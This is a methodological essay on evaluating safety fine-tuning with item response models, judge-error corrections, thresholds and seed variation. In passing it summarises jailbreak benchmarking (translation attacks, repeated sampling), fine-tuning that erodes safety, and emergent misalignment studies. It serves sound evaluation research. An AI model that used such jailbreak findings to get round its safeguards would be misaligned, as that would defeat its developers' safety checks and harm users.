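Suppose the models with the lowest starting scores gain most from alignment fine-tuning, and neither a ceiling nor the choice of scale explains the pattern. The training may work better on weak models, or it may work equally well on every model but better on easy items, where weak models still have room to improve. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, showed that total scores cannot separate these explanations.

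The two explanations call for different responses. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* (Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues, 2024) gives two hypothetical examples, a remedial programme that improves weak pupils' answers to every kind of mathematics problem and a basic-skills curriculum that improves every pupil's answers to easy problems. Weak pupils' totals rise most in both cases. A school should aim the remedial programme at weak pupils, but to make the basic-skills curriculum more effective, it should add harder material. Similarly, a developer who finds that weak models gain most might need to choose a different starting model or change the training data, depending on which explanation is correct.

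### Identical totals from different causes

We can reuse models L and H from the discussion of item response theory, whose latent propensities before training are θ = 0 and θ = 3. Half of the test items are easy (difficulty 0) and half are hard (difficulty 3). Consider two accounts of what the training did:

- Model-dependent effect: training raises L's log-odds of a safe response by 1.26 on every item, and H's by 0.14.
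- Item-dependent effect: training raises both models' log-odds by 2 on easy items and leaves them unchanged on hard ones.

| Safe rate | L, easy | L, hard | L, all | H, easy | H, hard | H, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 4.7% | 27.4% | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| After, model-dependent | 77.9% | 14.9% | 46.4% | 95.9% | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| After, item-dependent | 88.1% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 99.3% | 50.0% | 74.7% |

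On both accounts, L gains 19 points and H gains 2. We can't tell the accounts apart by estimating θ from the totals, because a Rasch analysis depends only on those totals and would give gains of 1.26 and 0.14 logits either way. If the effect was item-dependent, the estimated gains would differ ninefold even though training raised both models' log-odds by the same amount on each item, 1 logit on average.

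We can tell whether the effect of fine-tuning depends on the model or the item by scoring easy and hard items separately. L's score on the hard items gives the clearest evidence. On a test of 330 items, we'd expect L to pass about 25 of the 165 hard items if the effect depends on the model, but only 8 if it depends on the item.

This check requires both easy and hard items. On a saturated test, which has only easy items, an item-dependent effect would look like a gain of 2 logits in both models, and we wouldn't discover that the training had done nothing for harder requests.

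### A separate effect for each item

To estimate both kinds of effect at once, Gilbert and his co-authors use an explanatory item response model, which adds predictors such as treatment to an ordinary item response model. For subject j and item i:

log-odds of success = θⱼ + eᵢ + ζᵢTⱼ

θⱼ = β₀ + β₁Tⱼ + β₂Xⱼ + β₃TⱼXⱼ + εⱼ

The terms have the following meanings:

- Tⱼ is 1 if the subject received the treatment and 0 otherwise.
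- Xⱼ is the subject's baseline score, measured before treatment.
- eᵢ is the item's easiness, which is its difficulty with the sign reversed.
- β₀ is the average propensity of untreated subjects with a baseline of 0, and β₂ measures how strongly the baseline predicts the outcome.
- β₁ is the effect of treatment on an average item for a subject with a baseline of 0.
- β₃ is the treatment-by-baseline term. If it is negative, subjects who start lower gain more.
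- ζᵢ is the extra effect on item i, beyond the effect on an average item.
- εⱼ covers the remaining differences between subjects.

The total effect on one subject's log-odds for one item is β₁ + β₃Xⱼ + ζᵢ. Without the treatment and baseline terms, the model reduces to the Rasch model.

The easiness values and item effects come from a joint normal distribution with standard deviations σₑ and σ_ζ and correlation ρ. Treatment helps more on easier items if ρ is positive and more on harder items if ρ is negative. Treating item effects as draws from a distribution adds only two quantities to estimate, σ_ζ and ρ, however many items the test has. It also pulls noisy estimates for single items towards the average. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) describes the drawbacks of simpler approaches: testing every item separately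 produces many chance findings, and analysing groups of items requires choosing the groups in advance and assuming that the effect is constant within each one.

The correlation matters because it changes how far apart the items are. For treated subjects, item i has an easiness of eᵢ + ζᵢ, so the variance of easiness becomes

σ*² = σₑ² + σ_ζ² + 2ρσₑσ_ζ

When items are further apart in difficulty, the total score rises more gradually with the baseline, because the items' curves are steep in different places. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues approximate the steepness of the total-score curve for treated subjects as

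(β₂ + β₃) / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

where σ² is the variance of easiness in that group. A negative β₃ and a larger variance both flatten the curve, so an analyst who sees only totals can't tell which one is responsible.

For example, suppose that β₂ = 1, σₑ = 1 and σ_ζ = 0.5, and that the treatment has no true interaction with the baseline. If ρ = 1, the apparent β₃ in the total scores is −0.13, and subjects who start low appear to gain more. If ρ = −1, it is +0.11, and subjects who start high appear to gain more. If ρ = 0, it is only −0.03. Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that some pattern of item effects can reproduce any interaction between treatment and baseline. The proof covers total scores, IRT scores and latent-variable models without item effects.

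Item-level data can distinguish the two explanations. β₃ shifts a subject's log-odds by the same amount on every item, whereas ζᵢ shifts the log-odds on one item by the same amount for every subject. In a table with a row for each subject and a column for each item, β₃ therefore produces differences between rows, and ζᵢ produces differences between columns. In simulations, a statistical model that allowed for both effects identified the correct cause.

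The comparison between items has to use log-odds or a similar scale. A uniform gain in log-odds produces unequal raw gains on easy and hard items, so in raw scores fine-tuning seems to affect the items differently. For this reason, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues warn against fitting a separate linear regression to each item.

### What trials with people have found

Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues applied the method to a trial of a reading programme, in which 2,174 pupils answered 20 reading-comprehension questions in second grade. Without item effects, the treatment-by-baseline term was statistically significant at 0.08, with a standard error of 0.04, so pupils with higher pretest scores seemed to gain more. Adding item effects reduced the term to 0.06 with the same standard error, and it was no longer significant. The estimated ρ was −0.74, so the programme had helped most on the hardest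 questions, which best separate strong pupils from each other. This is the reverse of the pattern in L and H, where the effect on easy items favours the weaker test-taker.

Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues conclude that the correlation with item easiness drives any apparent difference by pretest score, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The item effects are well established, since adding two parameters for them raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 19 points. But including them reduced the interaction by only about a quarter, roughly what the formula above predicts from the estimated variances. The remaining interaction is estimated at 0.06, and its true value could be zero or could reflect a real advantage for stronger pupils.

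Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues then analysed 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million item responses. The datasets had between 111 and 102,873 people and between 4 and 134 items. Estimates of ρ ranged from nearly −1 to nearly +1, so researchers can't safely assume the bias goes in either direction. The treatment's effect on the spread of item easiness had a correlation of −0.78 with the change in the estimated treatment-by-baseline term when the researchers allowed for item effects. The theory predicts a negative correlation.

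The value of ρ seemed to depend more on the programme than on the test. In a trial in Ghana, effects were largest on the easiest items in all three subjects (mathematics, English and the local language), while studies of the reading programme tended to find larger effects on harder items. If alignment methods behave the same way, one method might consistently appear to favour weak models and another strong ones, even though both work equally well on all models.

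Item effects also make an average effect less certain, because a different selection of items would have given a different average. With I items, the standard error becomes

√(V + σ_ζ² / I)

where V is the squared standard error from an analysis that assumes equal effects on all items. In the most extreme dataset, allowing for item effects made the standard error more than four times as large, which is equivalent to losing over fifteen-sixteenths of the sample. Recruiting more people reduces V but not the second term. Only more items can reduce that.

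Some treatments had nearly uniform effects. In a trial of mask-wearing in Bangladesh, the effects on different COVID-19 symptoms were very similar, as we'd expect if masks prevent infections rather than treat particular symptoms. On a vocabulary test in the United States, the effects varied widely between words, perhaps because the lessons had emphasised some of them. Effects generally varied less on standardised tests than on tests researchers had developed themselves.

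The antidepressant analysis shows that item effects can be informative as well as inconvenient. It covered 5,314 people and the 17 items of a widely used depression scale. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressant, affected mood items more strongly than physical symptoms such as loss of appetite. Allowing the effect to differ between mood items and the rest explained about 50% of the variation between items. In a separate reading study, the passage each question belonged to explained 90% of that variation.

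Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues also calculated a 95% range for the drugs' effect on depression symptoms that aren't on the scale. They used responses simulated from the published results because the patient data are private. The range included harmful effects, so the drugs could make some symptoms worse even though they help on average. The same calculation applies to safety training. If the average gain is 1 logit and item effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the 95% range for a new item runs from about −1 to +3, and the training would make models less safe on roughly one new item in six.

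### Language models as test-takers

For a fine-tuning study, we can write the log-odds that model m responds safely to item i as

θₘ − bᵢ + t(gₘ + ζᵢ)

where t is 0 before training and 1 afterwards. Here gₘ is the model's gain on an average item and ζᵢ is the extra gain on item i. Adding 1 to every gₘ and subtracting 1 from every ζᵢ would leave the predictions unchanged, so analysts usually set the average ζᵢ to zero. "The gain" is therefore a gain on the average item of a particular test, and a test with more items of the kind that training improves will show a larger one.

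Unlike trials, which have many people and few items, fine-tuning studies have few models and many items. With four starting models, a treatment-by-baseline term is a line through four points, so it is safer to estimate each gₘ separately and to treat any relationship with the starting score as a description of those four models. Estimates of ζᵢ for single items are also poor, because each comes from only four before-and-after pairs, but averages over groups of items can be precise.

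Fine-tuning studies also use matched pairs, so θₘ drops out of the comparison, whereas a trial must allow for chance differences between its treated and untreated groups. But fine-tuning studies often use the same starting score both as the baseline and to calculate the gain, so a starting score that is low by chance makes the gain look larger. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the baseline on separate responses.

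Randomisation matters less for measuring each model's gain, since a model's weights don't change unless someone trains it. But no one assigns starting scores at random in either kind of study, so even a good estimate of β₃ wouldn't show that a low starting score caused a larger gain.

The error from the choice of items depends on whether item effects are independent or shared within categories. Suppose that item effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit. If they are independent across 330 items, they add a standard error of 1/√330 ≈ 0.06 logits to a model's average gain. If they vary mainly between the 11 harm categories that Taraghi and colleagues used, the standard error is 1/√11 ≈ 0.30 logits, as large as the gap between the log-odds gains of models A and B in the running example. Comparing two models partly cancels the item effects they share, but not the effects specific to one model.

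Such model-specific effects are likely, for instance when one developer has already trained on prompts like those in a particular category. Representing them requires an additional term for each combination of model and item, and one response per prompt isn't enough to separate that term from random variation. Collecting repeated responses to each prompt helps. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of safety data with a single underlying propensity, in which the main dimension accounted for 24% of the variation with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

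### Training data that resemble the test

Fine-tuning is especially likely to produce item effects, because the training data usually resemble some test items more than others. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues describe the same problem in schools. If a course on fractions ends with a test of all fifth-grade mathematics, scores may improve only on the fractions questions. If a course teaches test-taking tricks such as eliminating wrong options, students may score higher on multiple-choice questions without becoming more able. In a safety test, a model trained to refuse blunt requests for malware might improve on blunt prompts but not on those that disguise their purpose.

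Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how far training on questions of one difficulty helps with questions of another. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge with the Rasch model, using results from more than 4,000 language models per benchmark, and divided each benchmark by difficulty into ten equal groups. They trained seven instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested each on the other nine.

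Gains were generally largest on groups of questions close in difficulty to the training group. As the difference in difficulty grew, accuracy declined and sometimes fell below that of the starting model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, a Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its accuracy fell quickly on the harder half. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made the same model worse at easy questions.

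Gains in accuracy depend on the starting rate, but that doesn't explain this pattern. A uniform gain in θ would raise accuracy most on questions that the model answers correctly about half the time, whichever group it trained on. Kordi and colleagues found instead that where the gains occurred depended on the training data. Comparing different training groups on the same test group also holds the starting rate constant, so the order of the gains is the same on every increasing scale. Losses also remain losses on every such scale.

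These results suggest that the difficulty of the training items could accidentally favour weak or strong models. Training on easy items would make ρ positive and raise weak models' totals most, while training on hard items would make ρ negative and favour strong models. Two studies with the same starting models and method could then find different models more responsive only because their training data differed in difficulty.

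This evidence may not carry over fully to alignment fine-tuning, because Kordi and colleagues trained models to give correct answers, not safe ones, and refusal may generalise more broadly than mathematics does. Some training groups were also very small, with only about 76 questions each in the smallest benchmark (756 in total), and the models went through them five times, which makes memorisation more likely. ARC, a set of science questions, showed almost no gain anywhere. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gains spread moderately across difficulty levels in Qwen models but mostly not in Llama models. This difference suggests that how far training generalises can depend on the starting model, in which case no single set of item effects would fit both families.

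A researcher can measure how similar each test item is to the training data and test whether that similarity predicts ζᵢ, much as the antidepressant analysis used mood. If similarity explains most of the variation in ζᵢ, the gain on items unlike the training data better measures how receptive a model is. The gain on similar items still prevents harm if users make such requests.

### Languages in place of training

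Zhang and colleagues separated model effects from item effects on a large scale, although they compared languages rather than versions of a model before and after training. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and collected ten responses to every prompt from 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million responses in all. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. In the notation used here, their formula is

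P(safe) = σ(aᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (bᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

The subscript l is the language, aᵢ is prompt i's discrimination, and bᵢ is its difficulty in English. γₗ is the extra difficulty that language l adds to all prompts, δⱼₗ is how much safer or less safe model j is in that language than in English, and τᵢₗ is the extra difficulty of prompt i in that language. Switching from English to another language stands in for training, so δ corresponds to a model-dependent effect and τ to an item-dependent one.

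The formula has the same ambiguity as the one for fine-tuning, since raising every τ for a language and lowering its γ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by using the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages as anchors and requiring their τ values to be close to zero. They considered only prompts with safe rates between 5% and 95%, because a prompt that nearly every model passes or fails gives little evidence that it behaves the same in two languages. For all other prompts, they used a prior that pulls most τ values towards zero but allows a few large ones. Researchers studying fine-tuning could also use anchors, such as prompts unlike anything in the training data, but they would need a reason to believe that training affects those prompts only through the general propensity.

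Models responded differently to the change of language. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Since some models became less safe outside English and others became safer, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can remove the difference.

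Language also affected some prompts more than others. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than in English even after allowing for the general effect of the language, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the largest extra difficulty were often about theft or weapons. Some had been badly translated. In one, a request to hot-wire a car had become a request to warm it. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 most extreme values came from prompts with severe translation errors. In an average safe rate, these errors would have looked like effects of the language or the models.

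To check that the prompt effects were more than noise, Zhang and colleagues estimated them separately from two halves of the data, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90. They also tested how well the method predicted responses left out of the analysis, scoring it by the probability that it ranks a random safe response above a random unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. The full method scored 0.94, and dropping τ reduced this to 0.89. When they left out a whole family of models, the full method scored only 0.83, while simply looking up how often other models had passed each prompt in that language scored 0.86. The rest of the method therefore added nothing to the prompt effects for unfamiliar models.

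There are also fewer test-takers than it seems, because the 61 configurations are 16 models from five developers, run with different sampling settings. Translation differs from fine-tuning in that it changes the prompt rather than the model. The study shows that item-level data can separate the two kinds of effect, but not how large either would be after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models on the prompts with the largest τ as a next step.

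### When effects vary between subjects

Fu and Green (2025) argue in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* that hierarchical item response models, which estimate a treatment effect and a latent score together, can be badly biased when the effect varies between subjects. They criticise a version by Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen that assumes a constant effect and the same spread in the treated and untreated groups.

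In Fu and Green's simulation, untreated subjects have latent scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Treatment adds exactly 2 to every score, and an item response model generates five outcome measures, each with 13 levels. The method recovers the true effect of 2. They then add random variation with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to each subject's effect. The average effect is still 2, but the estimates are now substantially biased. This is a serious concern for comparisons of fine-tuned models, because researchers want to measure the variation between models.

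Part of the bias may come from a change of unit. The method fixes the variance within groups at 1, but the added variation doubles the true variance among treated subjects. If half of the subjects receive the treatment, the average variance within groups is 1.5. In the new unit, an effect of 2 becomes 2/√1.5, or about 1.6, even without any other source of bias. A change of unit scales all estimates in one analysis equally, so it preserves their order, but it would distort a comparison between two separate analyses. Fu and Green criticise standardised effects in general for this reason.

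One remedy, mentioned by Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues, is to let the treated and untreated groups have different variances. Adding a treatment-by-baseline term is not enough, because it captures only the variation that the baseline predicts, and the variation in this simulation is unrelated to the baseline. In a study with a few starting models, estimating a separate gain gₘ for each one avoids assuming a constant effect, but the results then apply only to those models.

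Fu and Green prefer to add many items into an index and analyse it with linear methods, which allow effects to vary freely. They show that an index of 20 yes-or-no items can be close to a linear function of the latent score. But they say the index should have few observations in each tail, a condition that safety scores above 95% violate. They accept that researchers who can't choose their outcome measures may need a nonlinear method. A single index also can't separate model effects from item effects, and Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues report that linear methods failed to separate them even with item-level data.

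Fu and Green offer a way to check the assumption of a single propensity. They estimate the effect on each outcome separately, then test whether one latent effect could have produced them all. In data from a 1,578-respondent experiment on attitudes to immigrants, the effects on attitudes and on policy views passed this test. A fine-tuning study could do the same with groups of prompts, provided it accounts for the different starting rates.

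## How do judging errors and random variation distort effects near the limits?

A safety score depends on the judge as well as the model, and near a floor the judge's mistakes can outnumber real instances of the behaviour being measured. If 1% of a model's responses are unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms, even if it catches every unsafe response. Scores also vary by chance, because the same model can answer differently on each run and the same training can produce different models.

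### What a judge's errors do to a rate

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a judge that labels responses safe or unsafe. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of safe responses that it passes. If m is the true misbehaviour rate, the judge correctly flags a share Se × m of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp)(1 − m). Adding these gives

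observed rate = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)m

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relationship for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. The factor Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, the observed rate is 2% plus 0.83 times the true rate. Real judges can be about this accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, although its task was to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar.

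| | High starting rate | Low starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| True misbehaviour rate | 30% to 3% | 1% to 0.1% |
| Observed misbehaviour rate | 26.9% to 4.5% | 2.8% to 2.1% |
| True reduction | Tenfold | Tenfold |
| Observed reduction | 6.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| True fall in log-odds | 2.63 | 2.31 |
| Observed fall in log-odds | 2.06 | 0.31 |

After training, both models misbehave a tenth as often as before, but the judge's verdicts make the training look nearly useless for the model that started at 1%. This is because most of the misbehavior the judge reports for that model is false alarms, which training doesn't remove.

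The judge's errors distort raw differences less. The constant 2% cancels when we subtract one observed rate from another, so every observed difference is 0.83 times the true one. Log-odds, a common remedy for ceilings, are much more sensitive to these errors. With this judge, the true log-odds gains of models A and B in the running example (0.98 and 1.28) would appear as 0.87 and 0.89, and B's lead would almost disappear.

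The errors also create a false ceiling. A model that never misbehaves would get a safe rate of 98%, and one that always misbehaves would get 15%. These limits correspond to the parameters d and c in the four-parameter item response model. A researcher who didn't know the judge's specificity might conclude that a flawless model could still improve by two points.

### Correcting for known errors

Solving the formula for m gives the standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen:

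estimated true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The correction turns an observed rate of 2.83% into (0.0283 − 0.02) / 0.83 = 1%. Researchers estimate Se and Sp by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the test and the labelled sample.

The correction fails when J is zero, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes this case. When J is small but positive, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers.

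Even with a good judge, a low misbehaviour rate is hard to recover because small errors in estimating the judge's specificity are as large as the rate itself. The 96.8% figure for GPT-5.4 came from 94 pairs, which gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. With that much uncertainty, no number of extra test prompts would let us distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the specificity is 98%, people would have to label about 3,200 safe responses to reduce the standard error of the corrected rate to 0.3 points. Estimating a raw before-and-after difference takes far fewer labelled responses, because the specificity affects it only through J.

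Chance can also push the observed rate below the false-alarm rate. An observed rate of 1.5% would give a corrected rate of −0.6%. Researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero, which makes the log-odds infinite again.

### When errors differ between models

Researchers who apply a single correction to several models assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is actually unsafe, not on which model wrote it. Lee and colleagues need this assumption to show that their correction still works when the test responses differ from the labelled ones. The assumption saves money because researchers can label one sample and reuse it for every model.

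*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the shortcut on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, whose correct answers are known. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38), and its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that made the wrong result look well supported.

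Another method starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, but similar values don't guarantee a good estimate. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with high confidence.

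These were tests of knowledge, but the assumption is no more reliable for harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels and found that the judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the kind of request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that unequal error rates can make the lower of two success rates appear higher.

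A matched pair doesn't avoid the problem, because fine-tuning can change a model's style, which can change the judge's accuracy. Suppose the true misbehaviour rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the new style lowers the judge's specificity from 98% to 96%. The observed rate then rises from 2.8% to 4.1%, making successful training look harmful.

### Incoherent answers that look unsafe

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an example of this problem. They trained each of their four models on five ordinary datasets, with four combinations of training settings and five passes through each dataset. They asked each version 1,840 harmful questions from four safety benchmarks. Two of the datasets, ARC (multiple-choice questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions), required very short answers.

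The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged as harmful. For each dataset, the table uses the version with the highest accuracy on the training task.

| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science reasoning | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
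| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Multiple-choice training on ARC appears to badly damage the safety of Qwen models and hardly affect Llama models, but at least some of the measured damage to Qwen is a judging error. When the researchers read the responses, they found that some models had learned to answer everything with a single character. For one Qwen 4B version trained on ARC, most responses to the harmful questions were incoherent, and Llama Guard flagged many of them as unsafe. A single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so these flags counted the model's lost ability to converse as a loss of safety.

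If none of the 48.7% of answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful was actually harmful, its specificity on that version was only 51%. Correcting the 48.7% with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 85%, both measured on normal responses, would raise it to 56%. The fall to 5.2% after BoolQ is also hard to interpret, because answering "false" to a harmful request neither refuses it nor helps with it.

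The researchers suggest always measuring perplexity, which is high when a second language model assigns a text low probability. For Qwen 4B, versions with higher perplexity also had higher harmfulness rates. Measuring perplexity can reveal that a safety score is unreliable, but not what the correct score is.

### Dropping the incoherent answers

Removing incoherent answers before calculating the rate may leave prompts that are not comparable with those in the baseline, because training affects which answers are coherent.

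Suppose a model misbehaves on 30 of 100 prompts, and training makes 20 of its answers incoherent but changes nothing else. If 15 of the 20 were on prompts where the model used to misbehave, the misbehavior rate among coherent answers falls to 15/80, or 19%, and training seems to have improved safety. If all 20 were on prompts the model used to refuse, the rate rises to 30/80, or 38%, and training seems to have done harm. A weaker model may produce more incoherent answers, so the size of this error can differ between starting models.

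In *Position*, a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report a study of emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. They trained two versions of a Llama 8B model on harmless but unusual data, one on unpopular tastes in art and music and the other on answers with references to manure and other waste. Each version gave 1,200 answers to open-ended questions. A judge rated 918 of the first version's answers as coherent and 54 of those as misaligned (5.9%). It rated 1,039 of the second version's answers as coherent and 47 of those as misaligned (4.5%).

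Using all 1,200 answers as the denominator reduces the rates to 4.5% and 3.9%, so over half of the gap between the two versions comes from the filter. If every excluded answer had been misaligned, the rates would have been 28% and 17%. That is implausible, but it shows how much the filter leaves unknown. Reporting safe, misaligned and incoherent answers each as a share of all prompts avoids the problem.

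The experiment by Gupta and colleagues also provides a baseline, which they compare with a published rate of 4.0% for a model trained on deliberately misaligned code. A rate of a few per cent after harmful training is therefore weak evidence that the harmful content caused it.

### Cutting a score at a threshold

Many judges score answers from 0 to 100, and researchers count an answer as misaligned if its score falls below a threshold. The measured effect of training then depends on how many answers score close to the threshold. Suppose that training raises the average score of both model E and model F by 10 points, and that each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

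| Answers count as misaligned below | Model E (average 30 to 40) | Model F (average 60 to 70) | Larger fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.0% to 25.2% (−24.8) | 2.3% to 0.4% (−1.9) | E |
| 50 | 90.9% to 74.8% (−16.1) | 25.2% to 9.1% (−16.1) | Equal |
| 60 | 97.7% to 90.9% (−6.8) | 50.0% to 25.2% (−24.8) | F |

A researcher can therefore reverse the ranking by moving the threshold, just as choosing easier or harder test items can. Comparing average scores avoids choosing a threshold, but an average can hide a few very harmful answers, and a ten-point difference may not mean the same thing at every level.

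Judges also favour round numbers. Gupta and colleagues rescored the answers of a model that another team had fine-tuned on legal data. The misalignment rate was 26.9% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42.0% when scores of exactly 30 also counted, so about 15% of the answers had scored exactly 30. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one, produced 32.7% under both rules. The result then no longer depends on how scores of exactly 30 are counted, but answers near the threshold still have the most influence.

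Switching judges changed the results about as much as many interventions do. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0%, although the answers and threshold stayed the same. If researchers switched judges between the baseline and the final test, that difference would look like an effect of training.

### What counts as misbehaviour

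Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be measuring different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods (ways to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) on three open models, using 50 harmful requests. They scored success with a trained classifier, a Qwen3 model that looked for specific and convincing help, and a keyword search that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

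Attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% by keyword search, the highest of the eight methods, but only 2.7% by Qwen3's judgments, the lowest. The researchers read 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No measure was consistently the strictest, since another attack had a success rate of 0% by the classifier and 37.3% by Qwen3's judgments.

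The number of attempts also affects the measured misbehaviour rate. When Llama 2 answered each unmodified request once, the rate was zero on all three measures. When it answered each request 100 times and one answer judged as misbehaviour was enough to count, the rate was 100% by keyword search, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. Repeated attempts can therefore move a model off the floor and reveal differences that a single attempt would hide, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each.

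Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw similar disagreements after fine-tuning. As they continued to train the smallest Llama model on general instructions, the share of responses that Llama Guard flagged as harmful fell, while the share that a second judge counted as complying with the request rose. Both measurements could be correct, because a model can answer a harmful question without giving dangerous information. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on school mathematics, Llama 8B was safer than its starting model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

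### The same training with a different seed

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed controls. Fraser and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They fine-tuned Llama 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each cut to 14,624 examples. They used five seeds for each combination and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests at two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. (Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words.)

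Every combination of model and dataset became substantially less safe, so the direction of the effect was reliable, but its size varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. This nine-point gap is larger than model B's gain in the running example.

A nine-point gap between the highest and lowest scores across five seeds implies a standard deviation of roughly four points. If two models both varied this much and each was trained once, their final scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be two standard errors apart. Adding more prompts wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same two training runs more precisely.

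Repeated tests of a single model also varied, usually more after fine-tuning than before. One Llama version criticised a racist request on one run and fulfilled it on another. A floor may explain some of the increase, because chance variation is smaller when the misbehaviour rate is near zero. With 440 independent responses, the standard deviation from chance alone is 1.0 percentage point at a misbehaviour rate of 5% and 2.4 points at 50%. An estimate based only on repeated baseline tests would therefore understate the uncertainty in the final result.

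The gap between two model families can also depend on the temperature setting. The fine-tuned Llama models were less safe on average at the higher temperature, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. In a smaller experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o mini became less harmful after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures, in which case the open and closed models didn't receive the same intervention.

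Safety fell far less when the researchers replaced the human-written answers in each dataset with answers that Llama itself had generated. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from the newness of the content. If so, the same dataset could disrupt some starting models more than others, depending on how closely its answers resemble what each model would already write.

### Why low starting scores seem to predict large gains

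Random variation also creates a false relationship between starting scores and gains. Suppose several models have the same true safe rate and training has no effect. Each measured rate is the true rate plus an independent random error, e₀ before training and e₁ afterwards. The measured gain is e₁ − e₀, so a model that scored low by chance on the first test will tend to score higher on the second.

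- Covariance of starting score and gain: −s²
- Standard deviation of starting score: s
- Standard deviation of gain: √2 × s
- Correlation: −s² / (s × √2 × s) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

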